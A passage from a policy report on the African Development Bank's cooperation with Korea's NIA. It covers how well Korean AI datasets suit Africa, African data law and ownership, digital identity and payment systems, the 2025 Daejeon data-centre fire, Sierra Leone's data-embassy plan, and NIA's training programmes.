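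Much of the data would be of little use in Africa even with full access. AI Hub's dataset-building guide, *인공지능 데이터셋 구축 가이드북*, covers examples such as Korean faces, Korean-English translations, images of Korean lettering and video filmed along pavements. A delivery robot trained on Korean pavements would be poorly prepared for an unpaved street full of motorcycle taxis. Facial analysis is also known to be less accurate for some groups. Buolamwini and Gebru found in 2018 that commercial programs misjudged the sex of up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women, but of fewer than 1 percent of lighter-skinned men.

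The newest data is at least as specific to Korea as the earlier data. SK Telecom contributed about 10,000 items for testing whether a model respects Korean law and social values, and LG AI Research collected data suited to Korean homes.

Language is the clearest case, because speech data in standard Korean did not serve even all of Korea. Koo reported that the 170 datasets NIA began opening in 2021 included recordings of the Gyeongsang, Jeolla and Jeju dialects, so that voice assistants could understand people from those regions. Korean recordings are therefore unlikely to help much with African languages such as Hausa.

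A few datasets in the guidebook, such as X-ray images of dangerous objects and scans of the retina, might also work in African countries. A knife in a suitcase looks much the same in Nairobi as in Seoul. A ministry could test this cheaply by collecting a few hundred local examples, having experts label them, and measuring how well a system trained on Korean data performs on them before paying for anything larger.

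African-language projects have shown that local institutions can build training datasets themselves. African Next Voices, which the Gates Foundation supported with a reported $2.2 million, produced about 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages from Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa in 2025. The recordings cover everyday subjects such as farming and health. The Gates funding was less than the average cost of two datasets on Korea's AI Hub. The comparison is rough because medical scans and voice recordings need very different work, but it suggests that an African ministry should not use Korean budgets as a guide.

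In February 2026, Google and African partners, including Makerere University in Uganda, released WAXAL, a collection of speech in 21 African languages. Both projects depended on people who speak the languages and can find speakers of different ages and regions and notice transcription errors, and neither needed a Korean dataset.

NIA's methods should transfer better than its data. Asia Economy's *'Core of Data Dam' Development of AI Data Quality Standard Proposal* describes a draft Korean standard that defines the quality of AI data partly by its diversity, accuracy, validity and usefulness to users. These criteria are not specific to Korea, and neither are contracts that oblige a company to hand over its data, independent checks on labels, or a scoring tool that Baek's department built for public agencies. The tool rates data on five criteria, including how easy it is to understand, process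 and link to other data.

Some of these methods have already been used outside Korea. *A Method and Application Case of Quality Verification of Global Benchmarking Data* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how TTA and NIA staff tried out their quality checks on Vietnamese data for comparing AI models, and discusses the limits of the approach. GovInsider reports that Korea has supported Laos on open data and Mongolia's statistics office on data quality. The Government of Peru's *Guía de calidad de datos de IA en el sector público* lists NIA's cooperation centre among its abbreviations, which hints at Korean involvement. These examples show that NIA has adapted its methods for countries whose languages and institutions are very different from Korea's, though they don't prove that the advice improved anyone's data.

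An African government might do best to follow NIA's steps in a different order, setting data standards and taking an inventory before it builds datasets. Korea built hundreds of datasets before it took a full inventory of what its ministries already held. In slides titled *Korea's Data Framework to AI-Enabled Public Innovation*, NIA executive Joo Ohk Choi now tells foreign officials that the first job is to set standards for classifying and describing data (Choi, 2025). An inventory and common standards cost far less than building 908 datasets, and they might have prevented some of the duplication that the auditors found.

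NIA could probably help most with data that African governments already hold, such as crop surveys, land records and hospital files. University projects can recruit volunteers to record speech, but they cannot make a ministry release its records. For more than a decade, NIA's job has been to persuade government agencies to clean up and release their records.

### African rules and regulators

Any such project would have to comply with national law, which varies a great deal between countries. The African Union (AU) has tried to bring its members' laws closer together, partly through its 2014 convention on cyber security and personal data, known as the Malabo Convention. It came into force only in June 2023, after a fifteenth country ratified it, and it binds only the states that have ratified it.

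The AU's Data Policy Framework, which its Executive Council endorsed in 2022, is a non-binding guide for governments writing their own policies. The AU recommends independent regulators, compatible national rules and common standards, so that data can move between African countries under proper safeguards. The framework treats data as both an economic resource and a privacy risk, so a government can cite it to support sharing data or protecting it.

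Around 40 of the AU's 55 members now have a general data protection law, though counts vary with the definition. Fewer have a regulator with the staff and budget to enforce one. In the West Africa Internet Governance Forum's *Final Communiqué* (2026), participants at a May 2026 meeting in Freetown complained of "uneven data protection enforcement". The UN Economic Commission for Africa's *Growth through innovation* (2025) describes data protection rules as outdated or missing in places, and calls for independent authorities and harmonised standards.

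Because of these gaps, the imaginary ministry might need five legal opinions and five consent forms to collect maize photographs from five countries. In a country without a working regulator, the project could start sooner, but farmers would have nobody to complain to if their details leaked. A foreign partner could also be tempted to start where the rules are weakest. The Bank could avoid this by asking every project to meet the same minimum standard, whatever national law requires.

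The UN commission warns that external forces often shape digital governance in Africa, and that the resulting frameworks lack local relevance. Korean advice on data rules could make this worse if officials copied Korean law. Korea's rules depend on a well-staffed privacy regulator and agencies with good records, so the same text would give little protection to a ministry that lacks them.

### Who owns the data, and who profits

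These questions become political when a foreign partner is involved. In December 2025, after a challenge from a consumer group, Kenya's High Court suspended the data-sharing part of a health agreement that the government had signed with the United States only days before. The case concerned patient records rather than AI training data, but it shows how quickly a data project can stall if the public suspects that sensitive information is going abroad.

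In most countries nobody can own a fact, such as the presence of rust on a leaf in a certain field. But the partners can agree by contract who holds the rights in the photographs and labels, who controls access to them, who may sell a product trained on them, and who shares in the income. Suppose African farmers supplied the maize photographs and NIA paid a Korean company to label them. If the contract did not cover the labels, the company might claim rights in them, and the ministry could need the company's permission to publish the dataset.

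Germany's development agency, GIZ (2025), argues that open datasets build trust and bring economic and social benefits. A small African company can rarely afford to collect its own data or hire a lawyer to negotiate for someone else's, but it can start working with open data the same day. Openness also lets outsiders check datasets for bias, a danger that the African Union's *Continental AI Strategy* (2024) stresses.

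Supporters of local control reply that equal access does not lead to equal benefits. The companies with the most computing power can gain the most from free data, and few of them are African. A foreign company could train a speech system on free recordings of Yoruba and sell the service back to Nigerians, and the speakers would get nothing. The UN commission reports fears of "digital colonialism", because large foreign technology companies profit from Africans' data without adequate regulation.

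Some researchers have tried to combine the two positions through licences. The Nwulite Obodo licence, drafted by African legal scholars, gives generous terms to users in Africa and other developing countries, while users in rich countries are expected to give something back. Rajab and colleagues proposed the Esethu licence in 2025, along with a set of isiXhosa recordings from South Africa. The licence is meant to return some of the benefits to the community that supplied the speech.

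The weak point of both licences is enforcement. It is hard to prove that a company trained a model on a particular set of recordings, and a university in Pretoria would struggle to pay for a lawsuit in California. Owning the data also does not bring in money by itself. Google's partners kept ownership of the WAXAL recordings they collected, but they cannot charge others for using them because the data is open.

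Korea's own practice gives an African ministry that wants some control over data a stronger negotiating position. Korean taxpayers paid for AI Hub, and Korea gives its own citizens and companies first claim on the data. A ministry that asked for the same priority for its farmers and start-ups would only be asking NIA to apply its domestic practice abroad. In the slides, Choi also calls for protecting the "sovereignty" of those who own or provide data, partly by keeping a history of transactions. The West African forum defined digital sovereignty as the ability to make informed choices, and explicitly not as isolation. The two sides seem close in principle, so any real disagreement is likely to be over contract terms.

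The best terms depend on the data. Leaf photographs with the farmers' details removed reveal little about anyone and are worth more when more people use them, so they should probably be open. Voice recordings are harder because they can identify a person and have obvious commercial value. A licence that favours local users seems worth trying, despite the problem of enforcing it. Korea's Data Safe Zones are a useful model for patient records. They are secured rooms where researchers analyse data that they are not allowed to publish, and Korea runs 14 of them at 11 institutions, according to DigitalToday. If an African health ministry had a similar room, NIA's experts could help prepare the records without taking copies back to Korea.

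## Digital public infrastructure and the hardware beneath it

Digital public infrastructure lets a government identify people, check whether they qualify for help, and send them money. If an app recognises a diseased maize leaf, for example, the government still needs these functions to get fungicide to the farmer. In the release carried by allAfrica, the Bank gives no example of a system that it and NIA might work on.

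### One subsidy claim

Suppose a maize farmer applies by phone for a $40 fertiliser subsidy, which is open to anyone who farms less than two hectares.

The farmer first types in a national identity number and confirms it with a code sent by text message or a fingerprint at a local shop. The identity system checks that the number exists and belongs to the farmer. This stops anyone from claiming under several names, but it doesn't show that the farmer qualifies.

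The agriculture ministry also needs facts that other offices hold. Through a data exchange, its software queries the land registry to check whether a person farms less than two hectares. In a good design, the registry returns only a yes or no and logs the query, so the ministry never receives a copy of the land record. Without an exchange, the farmer might have to travel to the registry, pay for a certificate and take it to the ministry.

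The ministry then pays the farmer. A shared payment system can move the $40 from the treasury's bank to whichever bank account or mobile-money wallet the farmer uses, and it records the transfer for auditors.

The health ministry could use the same three systems for a maternity grant, which is why people call them infrastructure. A weak system therefore harms every service that depends on it. If each system works for 95 percent of eligible farmers and the failures are unrelated, only about 86 percent (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95) will get their money.

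Nigeria tried an early version of digital public infrastructure in 2012, when it began sending fertiliser vouchers to farmers' phones. Akinwumi Adesina, who later led the Bank, was the agriculture minister behind the scheme. Connecting systems can be harder than building them. Salima Monorma Bah, Sierra Leone's communications minister, has called integration "the real challenge", especially for payments and services that cross borders, according to ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc.

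### Where AI could help

AI could help at each step, given the right data. Software can compare faces or fingerprints to find people who registered twice, but its developers need good images from every group in the population, including manual workers with worn fingertips. Software could also check a farmer's claim against satellite pictures of the field, if the land registry has accurate boundaries and links them to the right person. Software that spots suspicious payments needs past records in which investigators have marked the proven frauds.

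Even good fraud-detection software can harm honest farmers. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 claims are fraudulent, and the software catches 90 percent of them but also flags 5 percent of the honest claims. It will flag 900 fraudulent claims and 4,950 honest ones. If the ministry blocks every flagged claim, about 85 percent of the claims it blocks will be honest. Staff need to review flagged claims, and farmers need somewhere to complain. The West Africa Internet Governance Forum recommended both safeguards for AI systems that governments buy.

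In 2020, Togo's government wanted to send pandemic aid by mobile money to its poorest citizens, but it had no reliable list of who they were. Aiken and colleagues (Nature, 2022) trained a model to estimate poverty from mobile-phone records. The model wrongly excluded 4 to 21 percent fewer people than the geographic methods the government was considering, but the researchers calculated that it would wrongly exclude 9 to 35 percent more than a complete social register, if Togo had one. AI can partly make up for a missing register, but a government that can afford a good register should probably build one.

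### How Korea built its systems

Korea began issuing resident registration numbers in the 1960s. By the time the government computerised its main records in the late 1980s, nearly every resident had a number that ministries could use to file and match those records. The government set up NIA's predecessor in 1987 to support this work. Korean banks have also shared a payments clearing institute since the 1980s, so the state did not have to build a payments system from scratch.

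Online services for the public followed in the early 2000s. The interior ministry runs Government24, today's main portal, according to The Korea Times (2025).

NIA has mostly set standards, managed contracts and given technical advice, while ministries run the systems. It also helped develop eGovFrame, a free software framework released in 2009 that gives companies a common set of parts for building government systems. One aim was to make agencies less dependent on the large contractors that had built their software. NIA is therefore probably a better adviser on standards and procurement than on running an identity register day to day.

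Few African governments could repeat the Korean sequence. The World Bank estimates that roughly 850 million people have no official proof of identity, more than half of them in sub-Saharan Africa. Korea is also compact and densely populated, which made it cheaper to connect homes to fast broadband. It pays for maintenance from its own annual budget, whereas a system built with a donor's grant can lose its funding when the project ends.

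Mobile money is one area where Africa is ahead. In 2024, 40 percent of adults in sub-Saharan Africa had a mobile-money account, a higher share than in any other region, according to the World Bank's Findex survey. NIA may have more to learn from African countries about payments than to teach them.

### The Daejeon fire

On the evening of 26 September 2025, a fire at a government data centre in Daejeon took hundreds of Korean state services offline. The centre was run by the National Information Resources Service (NIRS), a body under the interior ministry, rather than by NIA.

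Thirteen workers were replacing lithium-ion batteries in a fifth-floor server room when sparks from a battery started the fire, according to The Korea Times. Asia News Network's *Police raid NIRS offices over South Korea data centre fire* reports that the batteries supplied emergency power and that workers were moving the equipment to the basement. The gas extinguishers did little because an overheating lithium battery produces its own oxygen, and firefighters limited their use of water to protect the computers, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Financial Services Restored*. They took nearly 22 hours to put the fire out.

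The Asia Business Daily reported that the battery was about a year past its recommended ten-year life, though it had passed its last inspection. NIRS said at the time that workers had cut the power first. On 7 September 2026, two days before NIA signed its letter with the Bank, Korea's Board of Audit and Inspection published findings that an unregistered company had done the electrical work illegally, that the first response was poor and that backup and recovery arrangements were weak, according to Kim (2026), in *차단 없이 작업·매뉴얼은 PC 속에…국정자원 화재 '총체적 부실'*. According to Kim's headline, the crew worked without disconnecting the power. Both accounts of the power could be partly true, because a battery stays charged after someone switches off the mains.

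The fire directly damaged only 96 systems (Lee, 2025, *South Korean government struggles to restore services after data centre blaze*), but the other systems in the building stopped too. Officials first counted 647 affected systems and took almost two weeks to correct the number to 709 (The Asia Business Daily, *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709*). Until then, they did not know exactly what had been lost, which makes it hard to plan a recovery well.

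After three weeks, technicians had restored 357 of the 709 systems, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Half of NIRS Fire-Disrupted Systems Restored... 21 Days After Incident*. Its percentages imply that nine of the 40 top-grade systems were still down. Technicians restored the last three systems on 29 December, and the interior ministry announced a full recovery the next day, 95 days after the fire, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*. In the meantime, people had trouble using mobile identity cards, sending parcels and booking cremations.

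Civil servants kept work files on G-Drive, an online service with no backup. Jennings-Trace (2025) reported in *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way* that the fire permanently destroyed more than 850 terabytes of these files.

Korea's disease-control agency coped better when it lost its reporting system for a month. Within a day, it had set up simple online forms for local health centres and told them to report the most dangerous diseases by phone. The forms recorded 3,913 cases, compared with 4,098 in the official system once it was working again. An African health ministry could prepare a similar fallback for very little money.

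Han (2026), in *국정자원 화재 1년…정부, 1만5천개 시스템 안정성 강화한다*, reports that the government has regraded about 15,000 state systems since the fire. Before the fire, officials had given low grades to some systems that affected people's lives and property. Systems in the new top grade must run in two data centres far apart at the same time and recover within an hour, while those in the lowest grade have three weeks to recover. Inspectors also visited 1,459 facilities and found 56 where operators had not properly separated lithium batteries from other equipment.

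The Daejeon centre is due to close by 2030. The government is discussing a replacement with private companies, including Naver and NHN Cloud, Han reports. The interior ministry has also removed NIRS from a scheme that stressed performance and efficiency, to put safety first, according to Choi Ho (2026) in *국정자원, '책임운영기관' 지정 10년 만에 해제*.

NIA is now directly involved in the repairs. In July 2026 it invited bids for three more contracts to design recovery systems, worth about 11 billion won in total, according to Han's *공공시스템 재해복구 설계 확대…정부, 110억원 사업 추가 발주* (2026). NIA could therefore share recent experience of planning for system failures with African governments, which may be more useful to them than seeing Korea's best websites.

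Korea's spending would be hard to match. The National Assembly approved about 392 billion won (roughly $270 million) for 2026 to cover emergency equipment, better recovery systems and the gradual move out of Daejeon, The Asia Business Daily reported. That is about twice what Korea has paid into the KOAFEC Trust Fund since the fund began. Other lessons are cheaper to apply, such as listing every system, keeping a copy of the data in another city and practising restoring it.

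### Power, cables and data centres in Africa

African governments would start with much less hardware. Ould Tah said Africa has under 2 percent of the world's data-centre capacity, according to allAfrica's *Korea and Africa Place Artificial Intelligence and Digital Infrastructure At the Heart* (2026), but the Bank gave no source for the figure. It is plausible and perhaps too high, since industry estimates are often below 1 percent. By comparison, Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people. Adil El Youssefi, who runs Africa Data Centres, says capacity needs to grow tenfold, according to allAfrica's *Africa Pushes for Data Sovereignty and Digital Independence* (2026). The shortage is real, although his company would profit from such growth.

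Obono Angüe's claim that 80 percent of Africa's data is hosted abroad is harder to assess, because the Bank quotes the minister without a source, a year or a definition of "data". The share could be very different for government records, company databases and the videos people watch. The claim is probably broadly right. In 2018 Calandro, Chavula and Phokeer studied local news websites across Africa and found that most used servers outside the continent. But the 80 percent figure isn't reliable enough for deciding how large a data centre to build.

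allAfrica reports that nearly one billion Africans are offline, including many who live within reach of a mobile signal. This fits an estimate by the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, that 38 percent of people in Africa used the internet in 2024. Mobile operators want governments to cut taxes on phones. A subsidy scheme that works by text message or through village shops would reach many farmers whom an app would not.

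About 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity at home. The Bank and the World Bank hope to connect 300 million Africans by 2030 through their Mission 300 programme. Data centres also need power that almost never fails, which is hard to get even in some large cities. Nigeria's national grid collapsed about a dozen times in 2024. Data centre operators there have to keep diesel generators ready, and their customers pay for the fuel.

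### Sierra Leone's data embassy

A government that stores its records in another country risks having that country's police or courts seize them. A data embassy reduces that risk. The government keeps the records on its own equipment in a friendly country, which promises by treaty not to search them.

Estonia set up the first data embassy in Luxembourg, under an agreement signed in 2017. Cyberattacks that took down 58 Estonian websites in 2007 had made the idea more attractive, according to the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*. The servers hold copies of Estonia's data and can also run its most critical services, according to e-Estonia's *Data embassy*.

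The *Agreement between the Republic of Estonia and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg* covers Estonia's data embassy. Luxembourg's officials may not search the data or enter the room where it is kept without Estonia's approval, though they can presume approval in a fire. Estonia's equipment is immune from legal process. International and EU law govern the agreement, and Luxembourg's law fills gaps where it applies. Either country can end the arrangement with 24 months' notice. These rights are narrower than the Luxembourg government's phrase "sovereign territory" implies, and narrower than the common description of a data embassy as a place where the owner's law applies.

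Sierra Leone wants to host data for its neighbours, a role like Luxembourg's. In November 2026 the Bank announced a $750,000 grant from the KOAFEC Trust Fund, according to allAfrica's *African Development Bank Backs Sierra Leone's Bid to Host Regional Data Embassy* (2026). The grant will pay for a feasibility study and preparatory work, and the Bank has not announced funding for a building. ECOWAS leaders have approved the wider plan, which is also one of the projects that ministers adopted at the Seoul conference, according to allAfrica's *Korea and Africa Adopt Ambitious Roadmap to Accelerate Continent's Digital Transformation* (2026). It received its first funding within about ten weeks of the conference. The Bank does not mention NIA in connection with the grant.

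Luxembourg could offer Estonia a top-rated data centre and excellent connections to the rest of Europe. In Sierra Leone, about 60 percent of people do not use telecoms services, according to Premier Media's *Sierra Leone Advances National AI Strategy to Support Digital Expansion* (2026). The country's energy minister resigned in April 2024 after weeks of blackouts in the capital. Solar panels, batteries and generators could keep one building running, but its users would have to pay for them.

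The law may be just as difficult. Estonia and Luxembourg are both in the EU and share its courts. ECOWAS is a looser group, and Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger left it in January 2025. A West African treaty would have to settle what happens to a country's data if that country leaves the bloc, or if soldiers take power in the host state. But small countries may be unable to afford a secure centre each, and sharing one could be much cheaper. It seems sensible to spend $750,000 finding out whether a shared centre would work before anyone spends far more on construction.

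### Hosting at home or abroad

Local hosting gives a government more control and makes it less dependent on undersea cables. In March 2024, damage to several cables off Côte d'Ivoire disrupted the internet in about a dozen African countries. During that outage, district offices could have kept using a land registry hosted in their own capital, but might have lost access to one hosted in Ireland. Nigeria is already setting national requirements for cloud services, and Shuaib Agaka's opinion article *Nigeria's Sovereign Cloud Moment* (allAfrica, 2026) presents this as a matter of long-term independence.

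Foreign servers can be cheaper and safer than domestic ones. A large cloud company spreads the cost of engineers and spare equipment over thousands of customers. Shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine changed its rules to let government data go abroad, which helped protect its records from missiles.

The Daejeon fire showed that storing data domestically does not guarantee its safety, even in a rich country. A second site helps a lot if it fails independently of the first. A data centre that works 99 percent of the time is down for about three and a half days a year. Two such centres with unrelated failures would be down at the same time for only about 53 minutes a year (0.01 × 0.01 of the year). If both depend on the same unreliable grid, much of that benefit disappears.

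Most African governments would probably do best to run essential registers at home, keep an encrypted copy abroad, and rent foreign computing power for occasional heavy work such as training a model. A ministry doesn't need an "AI factory" to check a farmer's subsidy claim, which takes very little computing.

The modular data centres in the Seoul declaration could suit the part kept in the country. A modular centre consists of factory-built units, often the size of a shipping container, that hold servers, cooling and power equipment. A government can start with one and add others as demand grows. It still needs electricity, a fibre connection and trained technicians, and it may depend on one supplier for parts. For fire safety, Korea's new rules require operators to separate lithium batteries from servers, which is harder in a container than in a large building. The Bank's summary of the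 declaration, carried by allAfrica, gives no number, size or location for the centres.

### Exclusion, surveillance and lock-in

People without a digital identity can lose services they used to have. In Uganda, three human rights groups estimated in 2021 that up to a third of adults had no national identity card, even though some clinics and a pension for older people required one. In April 2022 Nigeria blocked outgoing calls from about 73 million phone lines because their owners had not linked them to a national identity number.

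Supporters of digital identity rightly reply that paper systems exclude people too. A farmer who lives a day's travel from the land registry may never have claimed a subsidy. This justifies adding a digital route, but not closing the paper one. If the fingerprint reader fails, the farmer should still be able to claim with another document or a witness.

An identity number that links health, land and payment records also makes it easier for a government to watch its opponents. In 2020 Kenya's High Court halted the Huduma Namba identity scheme until the state had proper rules for it, and barred the collection of DNA and GPS coordinates. In 2021 the court ruled the rollout of the cards unlawful because the government had not first assessed the risks to people's data.

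Korea has had trouble with its own universal number, the resident registration number. In 2011 hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users of two Korean websites, including their registration numbers. People could not simply replace a leaked number, and in 2015 the Constitutional Court ruled that the law had to let them. NIA's advisers should mention this when they explain the convenience of a universal number.

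Good design can limit these dangers. The yes-or-no answers in the subsidy example reveal less than full records, and Estonia lets citizens see which officials have looked at their data. But access logs are of little use unless someone independent can punish misuse. In countries with a weak data regulator, it may be wiser to link fewer databases.

South Africa is the clearest example of the risk of depending on one supplier. In 2013 its Constitutional Court ruled that a contract with Cash Paymaster Services was invalid. The company paid social grants to more than ten million people, and the government then failed to arrange a replacement. In March 2017 the court had to let the company continue for another year because the grants might otherwise have stopped.

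Some governments try to avoid this with open-source software, whose code anyone may use and change. Ethiopia built its national identity system on MOSIP, an open-source platform from India. A government that has the code can change contractors without rebuilding the system, but it still needs engineers who understand it and may remain tied to the maker of its fingerprint scanners. The West Africa Internet Governance Forum also calls for "cloud portability", the ability to move data and software from one cloud provider to another.

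The NIA letter could also lead to lock-in, because NIA has a centre that helps take Korean platforms abroad. Before a pilot begins, an African ministry should get written agreement that it can export all its data in a standard format and hire a company from any country to maintain the system. NIA would find it awkward to object, since it helped develop eGovFrame partly to free Korean agencies from the same kind of dependence.

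## Training officials and advising governments

NIA could probably start the training part of the letter soonest, because it already runs courses for foreign officials every year. But about two weeks after signing with NIA, the Bank also launched a free AI programme for African public officials with UNDP, Google and Apolitical, an online learning company for civil servants, according to allAfrica's *African Development Bank Group and Partners Launch Free Ai Training* (2026). An official who only wants an introduction to AI can probably get it there without travelling to Seoul. NIA would need to offer more, such as practice on real government systems or advice on a particular ministry's problem.

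### What the 137 countries are

The Bank does not give a source for its figure of about 137 countries. The most likely source is a series of short courses and meetings that NIA has run since 1998. NIA's *Korea ICT Leadership Program* reports 5,629 participants from exactly 137 countries by the end of 2023. That is an average of 41 people per country over 26 years, or fewer than two a year.

A country is counted even if it sends only one person. In April 2011 NIA held a five-day course for 13 people from 10 countries, including Chad, Uganda, Zambia and Mozambique, so at least seven of the ten must have sent only one participant. The series also includes a forum for ministers and their deputies, so the total includes people who came to meet their counterparts as well as those who came to learn.

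From 2016 to 2023, NIA's courses and forums on digital government drew 6,113 people from 146 countries, according to NIA's *Global Academy*. The Bank used a smaller figure, but both measure attendance. NIA's more demanding work has reached far fewer countries. It has sent volunteers to teach computing in 74 countries, according to NIA's *World Friends Korea ICT Volunteers*, set up training centres in 46, and run jointly funded projects with about a dozen. For a ministry that wants sustained help, the numbers of training centres and joint projects are more relevant.

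### Five kinds of help

NIA and the Korean ministries it works for offer five main kinds of help.

| Form | Who pays | Who takes part | How long | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited course | Korea | Senior officials and managers | About five days | Contacts, a draft project proposal |
| Advisory study with a development bank | Varies | Korean experts and a ministry | Varies | A survey, plan or feasibility study |
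| Cooperation centre with resident advisers | Korea sends the experts; the host helps run the office | Local civil servants | Set by agreement | Advice, pilot systems |
| Joint project | $1 million from each side | Two public agencies and Korean IT companies | Up to three years | Studies, software, pilots |
| Information access centre | NIA equips it; the host runs it | Officials, students, the public | At least four years | Equipped rooms, trained staff |

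In the academy's sample timetable for an invited course, officials hear lectures on Korea's digital government plan, software standards and cybersecurity. They visit NIRS, the operator of the Daejeon data centre, and companies such as Samsung SDS and Naver. They also draft a proposal for a project in their own country. This may be the most useful thing they take back, since a ministry can show it to a lender. But because they write it between visits to Korean suppliers, it may favour what those suppliers sell.

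The Bank and NIA have worked together most on advisory studies, which they began a decade before their 2021 seminar. NIA's *Joint ICT Technical Assistance with IOs & MDB* lists a survey for an e-government plan in Mozambique in 2011, advice on Zambia's resident records in 2013 and an assessment of Togo's use of information technology in 2015. A master plan for a government data centre in Côte d'Ivoire followed in 2017, and a strategy for expanding Mozambique's government network in 2018. The two held a joint conference in 2019, but NIA's list, which ends in 2023, includes no further projects with the Bank.

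NIA does not say whether the governments carried out any of these plans. The Bank could probably find out from its own files.

Korea's Ministry of the Interior and Safety posts resident advisers abroad, who stay longer than visiting lecturers. They run cooperation centres jointly with host governments, where they advise, test systems and train civil servants. A resident adviser can help a team rewrite a tender or work out why a test failed, which a visiting lecturer can't. However, the ministry's *Current Status of International Cooperation in Digital Government* lists expanding markets for Korean suppliers as an aim. A host government should therefore ask someone independent to check any tender that an adviser helped to write.

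Kenya agreed to host one of these centres. Korean officials, including one from NIA, visited in about 2017 to prepare an office in Nairobi, which the two governments hoped to open by that July, according to the Ministry of ICT's *Operationalization of MOU between Kenya and Korea on e-Government Cooperation Centre*.

Joint projects require the most money from the partner. NIA ran 122 of them with ten countries between 2003 and 2019, according to NIA's *IT Cooperation Project*. If both sides paid in full, that is roughly $160,000 per project. South Africa, a partner from 2008 to 2010, is the only African country NIA lists. The work there produced modest results, including a study of computer teaching, guidelines on software built into devices, and some multimedia teaching materials. Bulgaria's project produced a more durable result, a technical framework for public services that uses Korea's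 eGovFrame. The partner's $1 million share may have deterred other African governments.

### NIA's centres in Ethiopia and Kenya

Under the terms in NIA's *Information Access Center Project*, the agency fits out and equips 300 to 400 square metres of an existing building. The host pays for staff, electricity, internet and upkeep, and must keep the centre open for at least four years. NIA sometimes pays for new equipment later, in return for another four years of operation. These terms give the host a reason to take the centre seriously, but a ministry with no budget for technicians could end up with broken computers.

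By 2023 NIA had set up information access centres in 14 African countries, starting with Egypt in 2004, according to NIA's *Information Access Center (IAC)*. Ethiopia received its first in 2013. On 16 January 2026 NIA opened another in the country's innovation ministry that focuses on AI and on training central government officials. DigitalToday's *NIA opens AI focused information access center in Ethiopia* describes a training room, a meeting room and five workstations with GPUs, chips used to train and run AI models. Five workstations are enough to teach a class or adapt a small model, but not to run a national service.

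Officials may also have to share the workstations. At the opening, Ethiopia's minister, Belete Molla, said that demand from the country's technology companies was already growing explosively. The workstations are Korean and come with a Korean-style language model. The centre should also help Korean AI companies enter developing countries. DigitalToday does not report the cost, and it is too early to expect results.

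About 500,000 people a year use NIA's 61 centres worldwide. That is around 8,200 per centre, or 33 each working day, which is a respectable number for such small facilities. The figures don't cover how many users are officials or what they do with their new skills.

NIA keeps in touch with the people who run these centres. In July 2025 it brought staff from 12 countries to Seoul for 11 days of training in AI, online teaching and keeping a centre running. *MMU’s Kenya-Korea IAC tops 2025 administrator training in Seoul* (2025) reports that the three-person team from the Multimedia University of Kenya's centre won the prize for best overall performance, presented by Ko, who later signed the letter with the Bank. The only Kenyan centre that NIA lists up to 2023 dates from 2007. If that is the university's centre, it has run for more than a decade beyond the four-year minimum.

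### Drones in Mozambique and courses in Cabo Verde

The KOAFEC Trust Fund has also paid for training by Korean institutions other than NIA. In April 2025 the Bank and Mozambique launched a $967,000 project to use drones in disasters. Busan Techno Park, a Korean regional technology agency, was to carry it out over six months, according to allAfrica's *African Development Bank and Mozambique Launch Drone-Based Initiative*. The partners planned to train 30 professionals and monitor five flood zones, APAnews' *AfDB Mozambique launch drones for disaster preparedness* reports.

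When severe floods hit Mozambique in January 2026, 20 people, including disaster agency staff and members of the security forces, had already finished the course and were flying missions with Korean specialists, according to allAfrica's *African Development Bank-Financed Drone Technology Responds to Devastating Floods*. The project took 15 months, longer than planned, according to African Review's *Mozambique advances climate resilience with drones*. The delay was lucky, because on the original schedule the Koreans would have finished about three months before the floods.

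This is a good result for a small project, since the trainees used their skills in a real emergency within a year. But they had Korean help, and the praise comes from the Bank's country manager and the head of Busan Techno Park, who are not neutral. Mozambique's disaster agency had also already used drones with the World Food Programme after Cyclone Idai in 2019. A better test will be whether Mozambicans can fly and repair the drones in the next flood without Korean specialists.

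Much less is known about the work in Cabo Verde. In its announcement of the Seoul conference, carried by allAfrica, the Bank lists "ICT capacity development in Cabo Verde" among the results of its partnership with Korea, but gives no date, cost or number of trainees.

The Bank provided $57 million for Cabo Verde's technology park. The park expanded from 6 training programmes in 2023 to 50 by early 2025 and trained 2,769 people in subjects such as AI and cybersecurity, according to eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on electronic commerce. Nothing published links the Korean-funded training to the park.

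### How NIA works with the World Bank

NIA is a "strategic partner" of the Korea Digital Development programme, through which the World Bank draws on Korean expertise. Between 2020 and 2023 NIA listed six pieces of work with the World Bank and none with the African Development Bank. The World Bank work included advice on Indonesia's public spending on technology, a data platform for farm trade in Laos and a toolkit for assessing whether a country is ready for digital government.

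Two of the six, both from 2020, were studies of digital farming in Myanmar. The army seized power there in February 2021, and the World Bank paused its payments to the country. The studies may therefore have come to nothing for reasons unrelated to their quality.

In an interview for the World Bank's *Korea's National Information Society Agency (NIA) is a trusted partner* (2025), Ko said that partner countries increasingly want practical skills in AI and data as well as basic internet access. On 1 December 2025, the World Bank and Korea launched a larger initiative for such work, the Global Digital Knowledge Center, which covers digital infrastructure, public services and the digital economy. It will work with Korea's "top digital agencies and firms", according to the World Bank's *New Korea-based Center to Promote Innovation, Job Creation and Inclusive Digital Growth* (2025). The announcement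 does not name NIA, though it is an obvious candidate.

The centre will produce policy guides, train leaders, hold meetings and award competitive grants for pilot projects (World Bank, 2025). The grants are the most important difference from the African Development Bank's letter with NIA, because an official who comes home with a good idea can apply for money to try it. The centre could also compete with the African Development Bank for the same few NIA experts. It has a head start and focuses on East Asia and the Pacific, though it is open to other regions. The African Development Bank could save time by asking to reuse the centre's guides and courses.

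### A loan for Tanzania

Korea's planned institute for AI and digital technology in Tanzania has a similar aim to NIA's courses, but it is a construction project financed by a loan. The Export-Import Bank of Korea approved it in August 2026 as the first AI project of Korea's concessional loan fund, the EDCF, according to *Korea Eximbank steps up financial diplomacy with 10 African nations* (Lee, 2026). The lender has not announced the size of the loan or an opening date.

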